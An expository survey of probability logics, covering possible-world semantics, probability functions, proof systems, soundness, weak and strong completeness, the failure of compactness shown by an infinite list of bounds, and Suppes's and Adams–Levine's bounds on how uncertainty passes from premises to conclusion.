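# Logics of probability: expressing uncertainty in a formal language, and when such a logic is sound and complete

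## Probability, formal languages and proof

A logic of probability, or probability logic, is a formal system for reasoning about how likely things are. It combines logic, which studies which conclusions follow from which premises, with probability theory, which measures uncertainty with numbers from 0 to 1. Classical logic deals with certainty, in that a valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion. Augustus De Morgan and George Boole combined the two subjects in the mid-nineteenth century, and Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Rudolf Carnap did so again in the twentieth. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists now use such systems, but they do not all mean the same thing by "probability logic".

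The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) distinguishes probability logic from inductive logic, which studies arguments whose premises make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, such as inferring that all swans are white from a thousand white swans. On the dominant view, probability logic is part of deductive logic, because its conclusions follow with certainty even though they concern uncertain things. For example, if the probability of rain is at least 0.7, it follows that the probability of no rain is at most 0.3.

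### Sentences, worlds and truth

Most probability logics start from the language of propositional logic. It has basic sentences, such as R for "it rains tomorrow" and C for "it is cold tomorrow", and connectives that make longer sentences out of shorter ones: ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). The arrow is the material conditional, so R → C means only "not R, or C". The letters φ and ψ stand for any sentence.

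In *Probability as a Modal Operator*, Frisch and Haddawy (2013) explain a possible world as a complete description of one way things could be. For the propositional language, worlds differ only in which basic sentences are true at them, so R and C allow four different worlds. The truth of a compound sentence at a world depends on the truth of its parts there: ¬φ is true when φ is false, φ ∧ ψ when both φ and ψ are true, and φ ∨ ψ when at least one of them is. A model is a set of worlds together with a record of which basic sentences are true at each. In probability logic, a model also includes a probability measure μ, which gives weights to the worlds.

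A sentence is valid if it is true at every world of every model. The valid sentences of plain propositional logic are the tautologies, such as R ∨ ¬R. A set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true wherever all the premises are true. For example, R and R → C together entail C.

### From worlds to probabilities

A probability function P assigns a number to every sentence, subject to three conditions:

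1. P(φ) is never negative.
2. If φ is a tautology, P(φ) = 1.
3. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Since φ and ¬φ exclude each other and φ ∨ ¬φ is a tautology, P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1. Probabilities are never negative, so none can exceed 1. If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then ψ and ¬φ also exclude each other and exhaust the possibilities, so P(ψ) = 1 − P(¬φ) = P(φ). If φ entails ψ, then ψ is equivalent to φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ¬φ), so P(ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ ∧ ¬φ), which is at least P(φ). The uncertainty of a sentence is one minus its probability, which is the probability that it is false.

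The second and third conditions refer to tautologies and to sentences that cannot both be true, so probability theory in this form assumes classical logic. Mathematicians more often use Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, which assign probabilities to sets of outcomes rather than to sentences, so that for a fair die the set {2, 4, 6} has probability 3/6. Kolmogorov also required additivity for infinite sequences of non-overlapping sets. This requirement remains controversial, and it is not needed when probabilities are assigned only to sentences of finite length.

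Two agents, Ann and Bob, will do for an example. Each spreads a total weight of 1 over the four worlds.

| World | Rain (R) | Cold (C) | Ann's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.2 | 0 |

The probability of a sentence is the sum of the weights of the worlds where it is true. For Ann, P(R) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and P(C) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The probability of both rain and cold is 0.4, and the probability of at least one of them is 0.8. Ann's uncertainty about rain is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

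Sernadas, Rasga and Sernadas (2016), in *On probability and logic*, proved in general that weights on worlds yield a probability function on sentences, and that every probability function on sentences comes from exactly one assignment of weights. The weights can be recovered from the probabilities of sentences. In the table, for example, the weight of world 2 is the probability of R ∧ ¬C, the sentence that describes it. With infinitely many basic sentences, no sentence describes a whole world, so they use a theorem of Kolmogorov's to show that the probabilities of all the finite descriptions still determine a single measure. A logician can therefore assign probabilities to either worlds or sentences, whichever is more convenient.

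### Why a probability is not a degree of truth

The connectives of propositional logic are truth-functional, so the truth values of R and C determine the truth value of R ∧ C, but the probabilities of R and C do not generally determine the probability of R ∧ C. Ann and Bob both give rain (R) probability 0.7 and cold (C) probability 0.5, but Ann gives their conjunction 0.4 and Bob gives it 0.2. Any value from 0.2 to 0.5 is possible, because the conjunction cannot be more probable than cold alone, and a value below 0.2 would make P(R ∨ C) = 0.7 + 0.5 − P(R ∧ C) greater than 1.

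Some writers, among them Hans Reichenbach and Hugues Leblanc, have nevertheless read probabilities as degrees of truth. Alfred Tarski and the philosopher Ernest Adams rejected that reading for the reason just given. Frisch and Haddawy used a coin toss to argue the point against fellow researchers in artificial intelligence. The next toss is certain to land heads or tails, but it does not follow that heads is certain or that tails is certain. In the same way, "necessarily heads or tails" does not imply "necessarily heads, or necessarily tails". By contrast, if "heads or tails" is true, then one of the two is true. They concluded that the scale from 0 to 1 runs from impossibility to necessity, not from falsity to truth.

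The same two authors borrowed a cartoon in which a general offers a president two missile shields. Plan A has an 80% chance of stopping each missile, and plan B has an 80% chance of stopping them all. If there are ten missiles and plan A's successes are independent, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Without independence, the ten separate probabilities are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.8.

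### Axioms, proofs and completeness

Validity means truth in every model, and there are infinitely many, so nobody can establish it by checking them one by one. A proof system offers another way, using axioms, which are sentences one may write down at any point, and rules for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets one derive ψ from φ and φ → ψ. A proof is a finite list in which every line is an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a rule, and a theorem is any sentence that has a proof.

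To prove things about probabilities a language needs an expression for them. Let w(φ) be that expression, so that w(R) = 0.7 is a formula on a par with R ∧ C. The system of Sernadas and colleagues has modus ponens as its one rule and two kinds of axiom. The first kind covers everything with the form of a tautology. The second covers every conditional from some probability statements to another that the arithmetic of the real numbers guarantees, once each w(φ) has been spelled out as a sum of weights of worlds. Tarski showed that a mechanical procedure can decide questions of this arithmetic, so one can always check whether a line really is an axiom. Here, slightly shortened, is how such a system gets Ann's probability for rain from two premises:

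1. w(R ∧ C) = 0.4 (premise)
2. w(R ∧ ¬C) = 0.3 (premise)
3. w(R ∧ C) = 0.4 ∧ w(R ∧ ¬C) = 0.3 (from 1 and 2, by propositional logic)
4. [w(R ∧ C) = 0.4 ∧ w(R ∧ ¬C) = 0.3] → w(R) = 0.7 (arithmetic axiom)
5. w(R) = 0.7 (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)

Line 4 uses the fact that if the weights x₁ to x₄ of the four worlds are non-negative and add up to 1, and if x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, then x₁ + x₂ = 0.7.

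A system is sound if everything its rules prove is valid. An axiom saying that w(R ∧ C) always equals w(R) times w(C) would make a system unsound, because in Ann's case the two sides are 0.4 and 0.35. Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness. One checks that each axiom is valid and that no rule leads from valid sentences to an invalid one.

A system is weakly complete if it has a proof of every valid sentence. For example, w(R ∧ C) ≤ w(R) holds in every model, so a weakly complete system must contain a proof of it. Weak completeness is enough for arguments with finitely many premises, since one can join the premises with "and" and prove a single conditional from them to the conclusion.

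Strong completeness also requires that whatever follows from an infinite set of sentences has a proof from that set. For example, the premises w(R) ≤ 1, w(R) ≤ 1/2, w(R) ≤ 1/3 and so on together entail w(R) = 0, so a strongly complete system would have to derive it from them. The system of Sernadas and colleagues is sound and weakly complete, but it cannot do this, because a finite proof uses only finitely many of the premises, and any finite number of them allow w(R) to be positive.

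A logic of probability can be sound without being complete. In 1995 the game theorist Robert Aumann listed axioms for sentences of the form L_r φ, "the agent gives φ probability at least r", which is short for w(φ) ≥ r. All of the axioms are valid, but Heifetz and Mongin showed in *Probability Logic for Type Spaces* (2001) that they do not prove a principle that every probability measure obeys. If an agent gives "rain and cold" probability at most r and "rain without cold" probability at most s, the agent must give rain probability at most r + s. Heifetz and Mongin built a model with infinitely small probability values in which all the axioms hold and this principle fails.

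Checking the axioms one by one would show that each is correct, but not that another was needed. A completeness theorem rules out such gaps by showing that the listed rules prove everything the intended meaning makes valid. The proof normally goes by contraposition. Given a sentence the rules cannot prove, one constructs a model in which it is false, usually from maximal consistent sets, which are consistent sets of sentences to which no other sentence can be added without producing a contradiction.

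### Probability in the semantics and probability in the language

Formal systems differ in where they use probability. Some keep the language of propositional logic unchanged and use probability only in the semantics, to interpret sentences and define which arguments are valid. The language contains the sentence "It rains tomorrow", but the claim that this sentence has probability 0.7 is not itself a sentence of the language. Whether an argument is valid then depends on how the probability of its conclusion relates to the probabilities of its premises.

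Other systems express probability in the language itself. "The agent gives rain a probability of at least 0.7", written w(R) ≥ 0.7, is a sentence in these systems. It is true in a model if the worlds where R is true have a total weight of at least 0.7, and false otherwise. In Ann's model w(R) ≥ 0.7 is true and w(C) ≥ 0.6 is false, even though Ann is unsure about both rain and cold. Because such sentences are either true or false, the ordinary connectives apply to them. For example, w(R) ≥ 0.9 ∨ w(R) ≤ 0.1 means that the agent is either nearly sure that R is true or nearly sure that it is false, which no single number attached to R can express.

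In *Combining Probability and Logic* (2009), Cozman, Haenni and colleagues call the two kinds of logic external and internal, and connect them with different tasks. An external logic, in which a sentence such as (p ∧ q) → r might carry the label 0.95, suits reasoning under uncertainty, where the usual question is what number to attach to a further sentence. An internal logic suits reasoning about uncertainty, where the question is the traditional one of which sentences follow from which. Sernadas and colleagues extended the language because they found that the notion of probabilistic entailment they thought best for the unchanged language coincides with classical entailment.

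With formulas w(φ) ≥ r and the connectives, one can also express "at most r" as w(¬φ) ≥ 1 − r, "less than r" as ¬(w(φ) ≥ r), and "exactly r" as the conjunction of "at least r" and "at most r". *Logic for reasoning about probabilities*, a 1988 conference paper by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo, gives a language that can also express that one event is at least twice as probable as another.

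Richer languages let w(…) appear inside another w(…). They can express, in an example from Frisch and Haddawy, that with probability 1/2 a coin is weighted to land heads two times in three. One probability measure for the whole model is no longer enough, and each world needs its own. Frisch and Haddawy illustrate this with a bag that holds two double-headed coins, three fair ones and five double-tailed ones. After a coin is drawn, "the probability of heads is 1/2" is true at the worlds where the coin is fair and false at the rest. That sentence therefore has probability 0.3, while heads has probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

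Adams's logic of conditionals fits neither description neatly. Adams added a connective to the language, written A ⇒ C here, that has no truth table. Its value is the conditional probability of C given A, that is, P(A ∧ C) divided by P(A). For Ann, R ⇒ C has the value 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, whereas the material conditional R → C is true at worlds 1, 3 and 4 and has probability 0.7. However, no sentence of the language states a probability, just as when probability is only in the semantics.

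### What the numbers stand for

The axioms of probability do not determine what a probability is. Length and area, suitably scaled, also satisfy them, but they are not probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a particular agent is, and a physical feature of the world, which some analyse as a frequency and others as a propensity. "California will probably have a major earthquake this decade, given the geological data" is an example of the first, "I am not sure it will rain, but it probably will" of the second, and the probability that a radium atom will decay of the third.

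The formal systems are therefore neutral about what probabilities mean, and the interpretation depends on the application. A computer scientist describing a machine that moves at random from state to state would take the numbers as objective chances. In philosophy and game theory, where several agents form opinions about the world and about one another, the natural interpretation is degree of belief, and the chapters ahead mostly use it. The three conditions then become requirements on a rational agent. For example, an agent who assigns 0.4 to "rain and cold" and 0.3 to "rain without cold" must assign 0.7 to rain, or their beliefs are incoherent. Under this interpretation, soundness means that the rules never prove a constraint that a coherent agent could violate, and weak completeness means that every constraint on coherent belief that a sentence of the language can express has a proof.

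## The standard completeness proof and why it fails for probability

The usual way to prove a logic complete is to build a model out of its sentences. The method is easiest to follow in a logic without numbers, whose language adds a single operator B to propositional logic, with Bφ read as "the agent is certain that φ". Zach's modal logic textbook *Boxes and Diamonds* (2019) gives the full proof for an operator that can stand for necessity, knowledge or belief.

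A model for this language has a set of worlds and, for each world, a set of worlds that the agent considers possible there. Bφ is true at a world if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible there. If Ann has ruled out only the two dry worlds, BR is true, while BC and B¬C are both false.

The axioms of the basic proof system, K, are all sentences with the form of a tautology and all sentences of the form B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). Its rules are modus ponens and the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is Bφ. Together, the axioms and rules imply that if some sentences ψ₁, …, ψₙ prove φ, then Bψ₁, …, Bψₙ prove Bφ. The agent is therefore idealised as being certain of everything that follows from their certainties.

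A sentence φ is provable from a set Γ of sentences if Γ has finitely many members ψ₁, …, ψₙ such that (ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ) → φ is a theorem. Γ is consistent if no contradiction is provable from it. If φ is not a theorem, then {¬φ} is consistent, because if a contradiction were provable from ¬φ, φ would be a theorem by propositional logic. To show that φ is not valid, we only need to find a world where ¬φ is true.

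### Lindenbaum's lemma

A single sentence leaves the truth of most other sentences undecided, so it is not a full description of a world. By Lindenbaum's lemma, every consistent set is part of a maximal consistent set, which settles every sentence. To build one containing ¬φ, we list all the sentences of the language as A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and start with the set {¬φ}. At each stage we add the next sentence if the result is consistent, and otherwise add its negation.

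No stage introduces a contradiction. If adding A and adding ¬A would each produce one, then the set already proved both ¬A and A, so it was inconsistent before the stage began.

The step from consistent stages to a consistent union relies on derivations being finite. If a contradiction could be derived from the union, the derivation would use only finitely many of its members, each of which entered at some stage. The latest of those stages would contain them all and would therefore be inconsistent.

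The finished set contains exactly one of A and ¬A for every sentence A. It contains every sentence provable from it. It contains a conjunction exactly when it contains both parts, and a disjunction exactly when it contains at least one. Membership in the set therefore satisfies the same conditions as truth at a world.

### The canonical model

The canonical model uses all the maximal consistent sets as its worlds. A basic sentence is true at a world Δ if it belongs to Δ. The agent at Δ considers Δ′ possible if Δ′ contains every ψ for which Bψ is in Δ.

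The central step, the truth lemma, is that a sentence is true at Δ exactly when it belongs to Δ. The proof is by induction on sentence length. Basic sentences satisfy the lemma by definition, and sentences built with connectives satisfy it because membership in Δ follows the same rules as truth. If Bφ is in Δ, then φ is in every world the agent considers possible at Δ. By induction φ is true at those worlds, so Bφ is true at Δ.

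For the converse, suppose Bφ is not in Δ. We then need a world that the agent considers possible and that contains ¬φ. Let S be the set containing ¬φ and every ψ with Bψ in Δ. If S were inconsistent, finitely many of the ψ's would prove φ, so the corresponding sentences Bψ would prove Bφ, and Bφ would be in Δ. So S is consistent, and Lindenbaum's lemma extends it to the world we need.

The non-theorem φ is now false at some world of the canonical model, so it is not valid, and K is weakly complete. The same construction gives strong completeness. If a set Γ, finite or infinite, does not prove φ, then Γ together with ¬φ is consistent, and some world contains ¬φ and every sentence in Γ.

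The proof extends easily to further axioms about belief. Zach shows this for Bφ → BBφ, which says that an agent who is certain of φ is certain of being certain of it. Suppose the agent at Δ₁ considers Δ₂ possible and the agent at Δ₂ considers Δ₃ possible. If Bψ is in Δ₁, then by the axiom BBψ is too, so Bψ is in Δ₂ and ψ is in Δ₃. Since this holds for every ψ, the agent at Δ₁ considers Δ₃ possible. This transitivity is the property of models that makes the axiom valid.

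### The same construction with numbers

A probability logic replaces B with numerical bounds, so its language has sentences w(φ) ≥ r for every fraction r from 0 to 1. Lindenbaum's lemma carries over unchanged, because it needs only propositional logic and finite proofs. Each maximal consistent set Δ needs a probability measure μ instead of a set of possible worlds, and the truth lemma requires that w(φ) ≥ r be in Δ exactly when μ(φ) ≥ r.

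If there is a largest fraction r for which Δ contains w(φ) ≥ r, the obvious choice is μ(φ) = r. For example, if Δ contains the bound 0.7 and none above it, then μ(φ) = 0.7. But Δ might contain w(φ) ≥ r for every fraction r below 1/√2, about 0.707, and the negation of w(φ) ≥ r for every other fraction. There is then no largest r, but the real number μ(φ) = 1/√2 satisfies every condition.

No real number can be the value of w(φ) if Δ contains w(φ) ≥ r for every fraction r below 1/2 but denies w(φ) ≥ 1/2. A number that is at least every fraction below 1/2 is at least 1/2, which Δ denies. *Continuous Markovian Logics Axiomatization and Quantified Metatheory* (Mardare, Cardelli and Larsen, 2012) gives the general condition for a related logic about the speed of random processes. The value must be at least the largest bound the set contains and strictly less than the smallest bound it denies.

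A consistent set can violate this condition. Let p be a basic sentence, and take the infinite list of bounds that illustrated strong completeness earlier, now with w(p) > 0 added:

w(p) ≤ 1, w(p) ≤ 1/2, w(p) ≤ 1/3, w(p) ≤ 1/4, …, together with w(p) > 0.

Every finite part of the set has a model. For instance, a model with two worlds satisfies w(p) > 0 and the bounds 1/3, 1/50 and 1/1000 if p is true in one world, with weight 1/1000, and false in the other, with weight 999/1000. In general, if 1/N is the smallest bound in the finite part, p can have probability 1/N. The whole set has no model, because the bounds together entail w(p) = 0.

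The set is nevertheless consistent in any sound system with finite proofs. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many members of the set. Those members have a model, so by soundness the contradiction would be true in that model, which is impossible. By Lindenbaum's lemma, the set therefore extends to a maximal consistent set Δ, which is a world of the canonical model.

The recipe for μ fails at this world. Since w(p) ≤ 1/n is short for w(¬p) ≥ 1 − 1/n, Δ contains every lower bound on w(¬p) below 1. The smallest number that satisfies all these bounds is 1, so the recipe sets μ(¬p) = 1 and μ(p) = 0. This is a probability function, but it makes w(p) > 0 false, and that formula belongs to Δ. No other choice of μ works, because Δ has no model.

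*A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities*, by Halpern and Pucella, uses the same example to explain why the standard method cannot be applied to its logic. That logic concerns the highest probability that any measure in a given set assigns to an event, and ordinary probability is the case where the set has one member. Heifetz and Mongin found the same problem at 1/2 instead of 0, using a set of formulas that requires w(φ) to be less than 1/2 but greater than every fraction below 1/2.

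### Compactness

A logic is compact if a set of sentences has a model whenever each of its finite subsets has one. The set above shows that the logic of w is not compact. This rules out strong completeness for every finitary system, whatever its axioms, by the following argument:

1. Suppose that a system is sound, finitary and strongly complete, and that a set Γ has no model.
2. Γ then entails the contradiction R ∧ ¬R, because there is no world where all of Γ is true and R ∧ ¬R is false.
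3. By strong completeness, there is a proof of R ∧ ¬R from Γ.
4. Since the proof is finite, it uses only a finite subset Γ₀ of Γ.
5. By soundness, R ∧ ¬R is true wherever all of Γ₀ is true, so Γ₀ has no model either.

Any set without a model therefore has a finite subset without a model, which is another way of stating compactness. The 1/n set has no model, although each of its finite subsets has one, so no such system exists.

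Heifetz and Mongin closed the gap in Aumann's axioms by adding a finitary rule. No such rule can restore strong completeness, because the argument against it applies to any finitary system, even one that has every valid sentence as an axiom. The argument assumes that proofs are finite, that probabilities are real numbers, and that the language can express both w(p) > 0 and each of the bounds 1/n. Logicians have tried dropping each of these assumptions. *Dynamic Probability Logics* (2024), for example, uses an infinitary rule and adapts Lindenbaum's construction so that whenever the construction rejects a bound r, it also rejects some particular smaller bound.

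Weakening the language can restore compactness. Pourmahdian and Zoghifard (2018), in *Probability Logic*, trace the failure partly to negation, which turns "at least" into "less than". They prove compactness for a fragment with "at least r" in which negation applies only to basic sentences. This fragment can express w(p) ≤ 1/n but not w(p) > 0.

Their proof combines the models of the finite parts into one model, where each event's probability is a limit of its probabilities in those models. A limit of numbers that are all at least r is also at least r, so the "at least" sentences remain true. But a limit of positive numbers can be zero, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., so w(p) > 0 could become false. The compact fragment is therefore seriously limited, since it cannot express that an agent gives rain a probability strictly below 0.7.

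Avoiding strict inequalities is not always enough. Pourmahdian and Zoghifard next allowed "at most r" to apply to any sentence, including sentences about probabilities. They considered an agent who is unsure of the probability of p. The agent gives probability 0 to "w(p) is 0 or 1" and, for each i, probability at most 1/2 to "w(p) lies between 1/2ⁱ and 1 − 1/2ⁱ".

Any finite set of these conditions has a model with two worlds, each of which the agent gives probability 1/2. At one world w(p) is 1/2, and at the other it is positive but too small to lie in any of the intervals mentioned in the set. All the conditions together have no model if probabilities add up over infinite sequences of disjoint events, as Kolmogorov required. Each interval contains the one before, and together they cover everything strictly between 0 and 1, so this range has probability at most 1/2, but the first condition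 gives it probability 1. If probabilities need only add up over finitely many disjoint events, the conditions do have a model, and Pourmahdian and Zoghifard proved that the enlarged fragment is compact.

### Why weak completeness survives

A finitary system can still prove every valid sentence. Refuting an unprovable φ takes only a model of ¬φ, not a model of a maximal consistent set that contains ¬φ, and ¬φ mentions only finitely many numbers. It can require w(p) to be positive and at most 1/1000, but setting w(p) to 1/1000 satisfies both conditions. Halpern and Pucella therefore gave up the single canonical model and built a separate model for each consistent sentence. A sentence with N basic sentences needs at most 2ᴺ worlds, so a sentence about rain and cold needs no more than the four in Ann's table. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had earlier proved completeness for their logic of inequalities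 in much the same way, one formula at a time.

Heifetz and Mongin kept the maximal consistent sets but restricted the language to match the sentence in question. The only bounds allowed are fractions from 0 to 1 whose denominator is the smallest common denominator of the numbers in that sentence. If the denominator is 10, there are eleven possible bounds, so there is always a largest one that the set accepts. If a set accepts 0.4 as a lower bound and denies 0.5, a probability of 0.45 satisfies both conditions. Most of their proof is about choosing such values for all the sentences at once so that they add up as probabilities should.

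*Complete Deductive Systems for Probability Logic with Application to Harsanyi Type Spaces* (Zhou 2007) describes the same difference between finite and infinite sets in terms of proofs. For any sentence γ and any bound w(φ) ≥ r, there is a small positive fraction ε such that if γ → w(φ) ≥ r − ε is provable, so is γ → w(φ) ≥ r. The value of ε depends only on the form of the sentences.

For example, let γ state that "rain and cold" has probability at least 0.4 and "rain without cold" at least 0.3. The best lower bound on the probability of rain that follows is 0.7, so γ proves no bound closer to 0.8. The 1/n set has no such ε. It proves w(¬p) ≥ 1 − 1/n for every n, so its bounds come arbitrarily close to 1, but it does not prove w(¬p) ≥ 1.

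### An agent whose opinions fit no number

An agent could hold the opinions in the 1/n set for understandable reasons. Suppose Cleo throws a dart with an infinitely fine tip at a line, and thinks it is equally likely to hit any point. Let p be "the dart lands exactly on the midpoint". For any n, there are n points as likely as the midpoint, and the dart can hit only one of them, so she gives p a probability of at most 1/n. But the dart could land on the midpoint, so she gives p a probability above zero.

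Any finite set of these opinions of Cleo's agrees with some probability function, so no finitary proof can derive a contradiction from them. Yet no real number is the probability that Cleo gives p.

Cleo could give p probability zero and accept that an event with probability zero may still happen, as the usual mathematical treatment of the dart does. The alternative is to keep her opinions and change which numbers can be probabilities, giving p an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every 1/n.

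*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* obtains values of this kind from the compactness of first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". It lists the conditions that the probabilities must meet, checks that every finite set of them has a model, and concludes that a single model meets them all. This step is valid because first-order logic does not require the numbers in a model to be the real numbers. Cleo's opinions are therefore incoherent only if coherent degrees of belief must be real numbers, and the three conditions on a probability function do not by themselves settle whether they must.

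Zhou compares weak and strong completeness with a distinction in game theory. Game theorists may describe a player by an infinite list of the player's beliefs about the world, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. The list is coherent if its levels do not contradict one another. It is a type if a single probability measure on the states of a model yields all of it. In this comparison, coherence corresponds to weak completeness, and the claim that all coherent beliefs are types corresponds to strong completeness. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet had shown that this claim is false in general.

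Cleo gives ¬p at least every probability below 1 but refuses to give it 1. A rule against such refusals would exclude the 1/n set, but Zhou proved that in a language where w can appear inside w, some consistent sets that obey the rule still have no model. Strong completeness fails even when the language has only finitely many fractions.

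## Classical logic judged by probability instead of truth

The 1/n set can be written only in a language that can state bounds on probabilities. Logics that use probability only in their semantics cannot state such bounds. Their completeness is easy to prove, even with infinitely many premises, because their valid arguments are exactly the classical ones. It is harder to determine how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be, given the uncertainty of its premises.

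### Three definitions of validity

Let an argument have premises γ₁, …, γₙ and conclusion φ, and write U(φ) for the uncertainty of φ, 1 − P(φ). The argument is classically valid if its premises entail φ. Probability offers three other definitions:

- The argument *preserves certainty* if every probability function that gives all the premises probability 1 also gives φ probability 1. Hugues Leblanc used this definition in 1983.
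- The argument is *p-valid* if U(φ) ≤ U(γ₁) + … + U(γₙ) for every probability function.
- The argument *preserves near-certainty* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any probability function that gives each premise more than 1 − δ gives φ more than 1 − ε.

All three definitions pick out exactly the classically valid arguments, even though preserving certainty seems the weakest requirement because it constrains only agents who have no doubts about the premises. The proof uses a cycle of implications.

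*Classically valid arguments are p-valid.* This is Suppes's bound, and it takes two lines:

U(φ) ≤ U(γ₁ ∧ … ∧ γₙ) = P(¬γ₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬γₙ)

≤ P(¬γ₁) + … + P(¬γₙ) = U(γ₁) + … + U(γₙ).

The first line holds because the premises together entail φ, so φ is at least as probable as their conjunction. The second holds because the sum counts a world once for each premise that is false there, while the disjunction counts it only once.

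*p-valid arguments preserve near-certainty.* Given ε, let δ be ε/n. If each of the n premises has an uncertainty below δ, the uncertainties add up to less than ε, so U(φ) is less than ε.

*Arguments that preserve near-certainty also preserve certainty.* If every premise has probability 1, then each has probability above 1 − δ for every positive δ. The conclusion φ therefore has probability above 1 − ε for every positive ε, so P(φ) = 1.

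*Arguments that preserve certainty are classically valid.* Suppose an argument is not classically valid. Then at some world all its premises are true and its conclusion φ is false. Putting all the weight on that world gives probability 1 to every sentence true there and 0 to every other sentence, so the world's truth assignment is itself a probability function. It gives the premises probability 1 and φ probability 0, so the argument does not preserve certainty.

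The ordinary rules of propositional logic are therefore sound and complete for all three definitions. This also holds for infinitely many premises. Classical propositional logic is compact, so whatever follows from an infinite set of premises follows from finitely many of them, and Suppes's bound applies to those.

Some probabilistic definitions of validity do not give classical logic. Suppose an argument is valid when its conclusion reaches some threshold, such as 0.5, whenever each premise does. Ann gives rain (R) probability 0.7 and cold (C) 0.5, but R ∧ C only 0.4, so inferring a conjunction from its two parts is invalid. *Probabilistic consequence relations* (Égré and Ripley, 2024) contrasts this with a definition that turns the whole argument into one material conditional, from the conjunction of the premises to the conclusion, and requires that conditional always to reach the threshold.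 Only classically valid arguments then pass, whatever positive threshold is used, because a conditional that is not a tautology is false at some world, and putting all the weight there gives it probability 0.

### What uncertain premises guarantee

In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) stated that if each of the n premises of a valid argument has probability at least 1 − ε, the conclusion has probability at least 1 − nε. He took this to support the common-sense suspicion of elaborate arguments about politics or personal motives, whose premises may be doubtful taken together even when the logic is valid.

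In an example from Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), a notice announces that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. A student named John meets Bright, who says he is not lecturing, and John concludes that Dullard is. The notice could be wrong and Bright could be lying, but if John gives each of these two premises a probability of at least 99%, he must give the conclusion at least 98%. Edgington illustrates this with a matchbox of length 1, in which two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise, must overlap by at least 0.7.

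An invalid argument gives no such guarantee. Someone who thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But someone who thinks it 90% likely that Mary will beat John in a tennis tournament, and 80% likely that John will beat Sue, can consistently give any probability to Mary beating Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

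No bound lower than the sum of the premises' uncertainties holds for every valid argument. Suppose the premises can all be true together, and the conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is dropped. Then for each premise there is a world where that premise and the conclusion are false and the other premises are true. If the uncertainties add up to at most 1, each of these worlds can have a probability equal to its premise's uncertainty, with the remaining probability on a world where all the premises are true. The conclusion's uncertainty then equals the sum. Ten premises of probability 0.9 can therefore lead to a conclusion of probability 0, as in the lottery paradox.

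In this worst case, no two premises are ever false together. Independent premises are sometimes false together, which raises the lower bound on the conclusion's probability. With ten independent premises of probability 0.95, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, whereas Suppes's bound guarantees only 0.50.

### Weighting premises by how essential they are

Suppes's bound can be higher than necessary when an argument has more premises than it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with premises p, q, r and s, which have probabilities 10/11, 9/11, 9/11 and 7/11, and the conclusion p ∧ (q ∨ r). The premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, so the bound on the conclusion's uncertainty is their sum, 9/11. The conclusion follows without s, and dropping s lowers the bound to 5/11.

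In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine replaced the plain sum with a weighted one. They call a set of premises essential if the conclusion does not follow from the premises outside it, and minimal essential if no smaller part of it is essential. In the example, {p} is minimal essential because q, r and s do not entail the conclusion. So is {q, r}, because the conclusion still follows if either q or r is removed, but not if both are. A premise has weight 1/c, where c is the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it, or weight 0 if no such set contains it.

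| Premise | Uncertainty | Weight | Weight × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/11 | 1 | 1/11 |
| q | 2/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| r | 2/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| s | 4/11 | 0 | 0 |

The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the last column, 3/11, so its probability is at least 8/11.

The weighted sum is a bound because, in any world where the conclusion is false, the weights of the false premises add up to at least 1. Those premises form an essential set, since the others are all true and the conclusion is not. This set contains a minimal essential set, and if that has k members, each of them has a weight of at least 1/k. Averaging over all worlds according to their probabilities then shows that U(φ) is at most the sum of each premise's weight times its uncertainty.

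The bound of 3/11 is exact, because the conclusion's uncertainty reaches it when p alone is false with probability 1/11 and q and r are false together with probability 2/11. The example does not need the weights, since the conclusion follows from p and q alone and their uncertainties add up to 3/11. Choosing the best premises can even give a tighter bound than the weighted sum. If r had an uncertainty of 6/11, the weighted sum would rise to 5/11, but p and q would still guarantee that the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11.

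The weights tighten the bound when no small group of premises matters more than the rest. Suppose the premises are A, B and C, each with uncertainty 0.1, and the conclusion is that at least two of them are true. Any two premises entail the conclusion, so its uncertainty is at most 0.2. Each minimal essential set has two members, so every weight is 1/2 and the weighted bound is 0.15, which Adams and Levine show to be the exact maximum.

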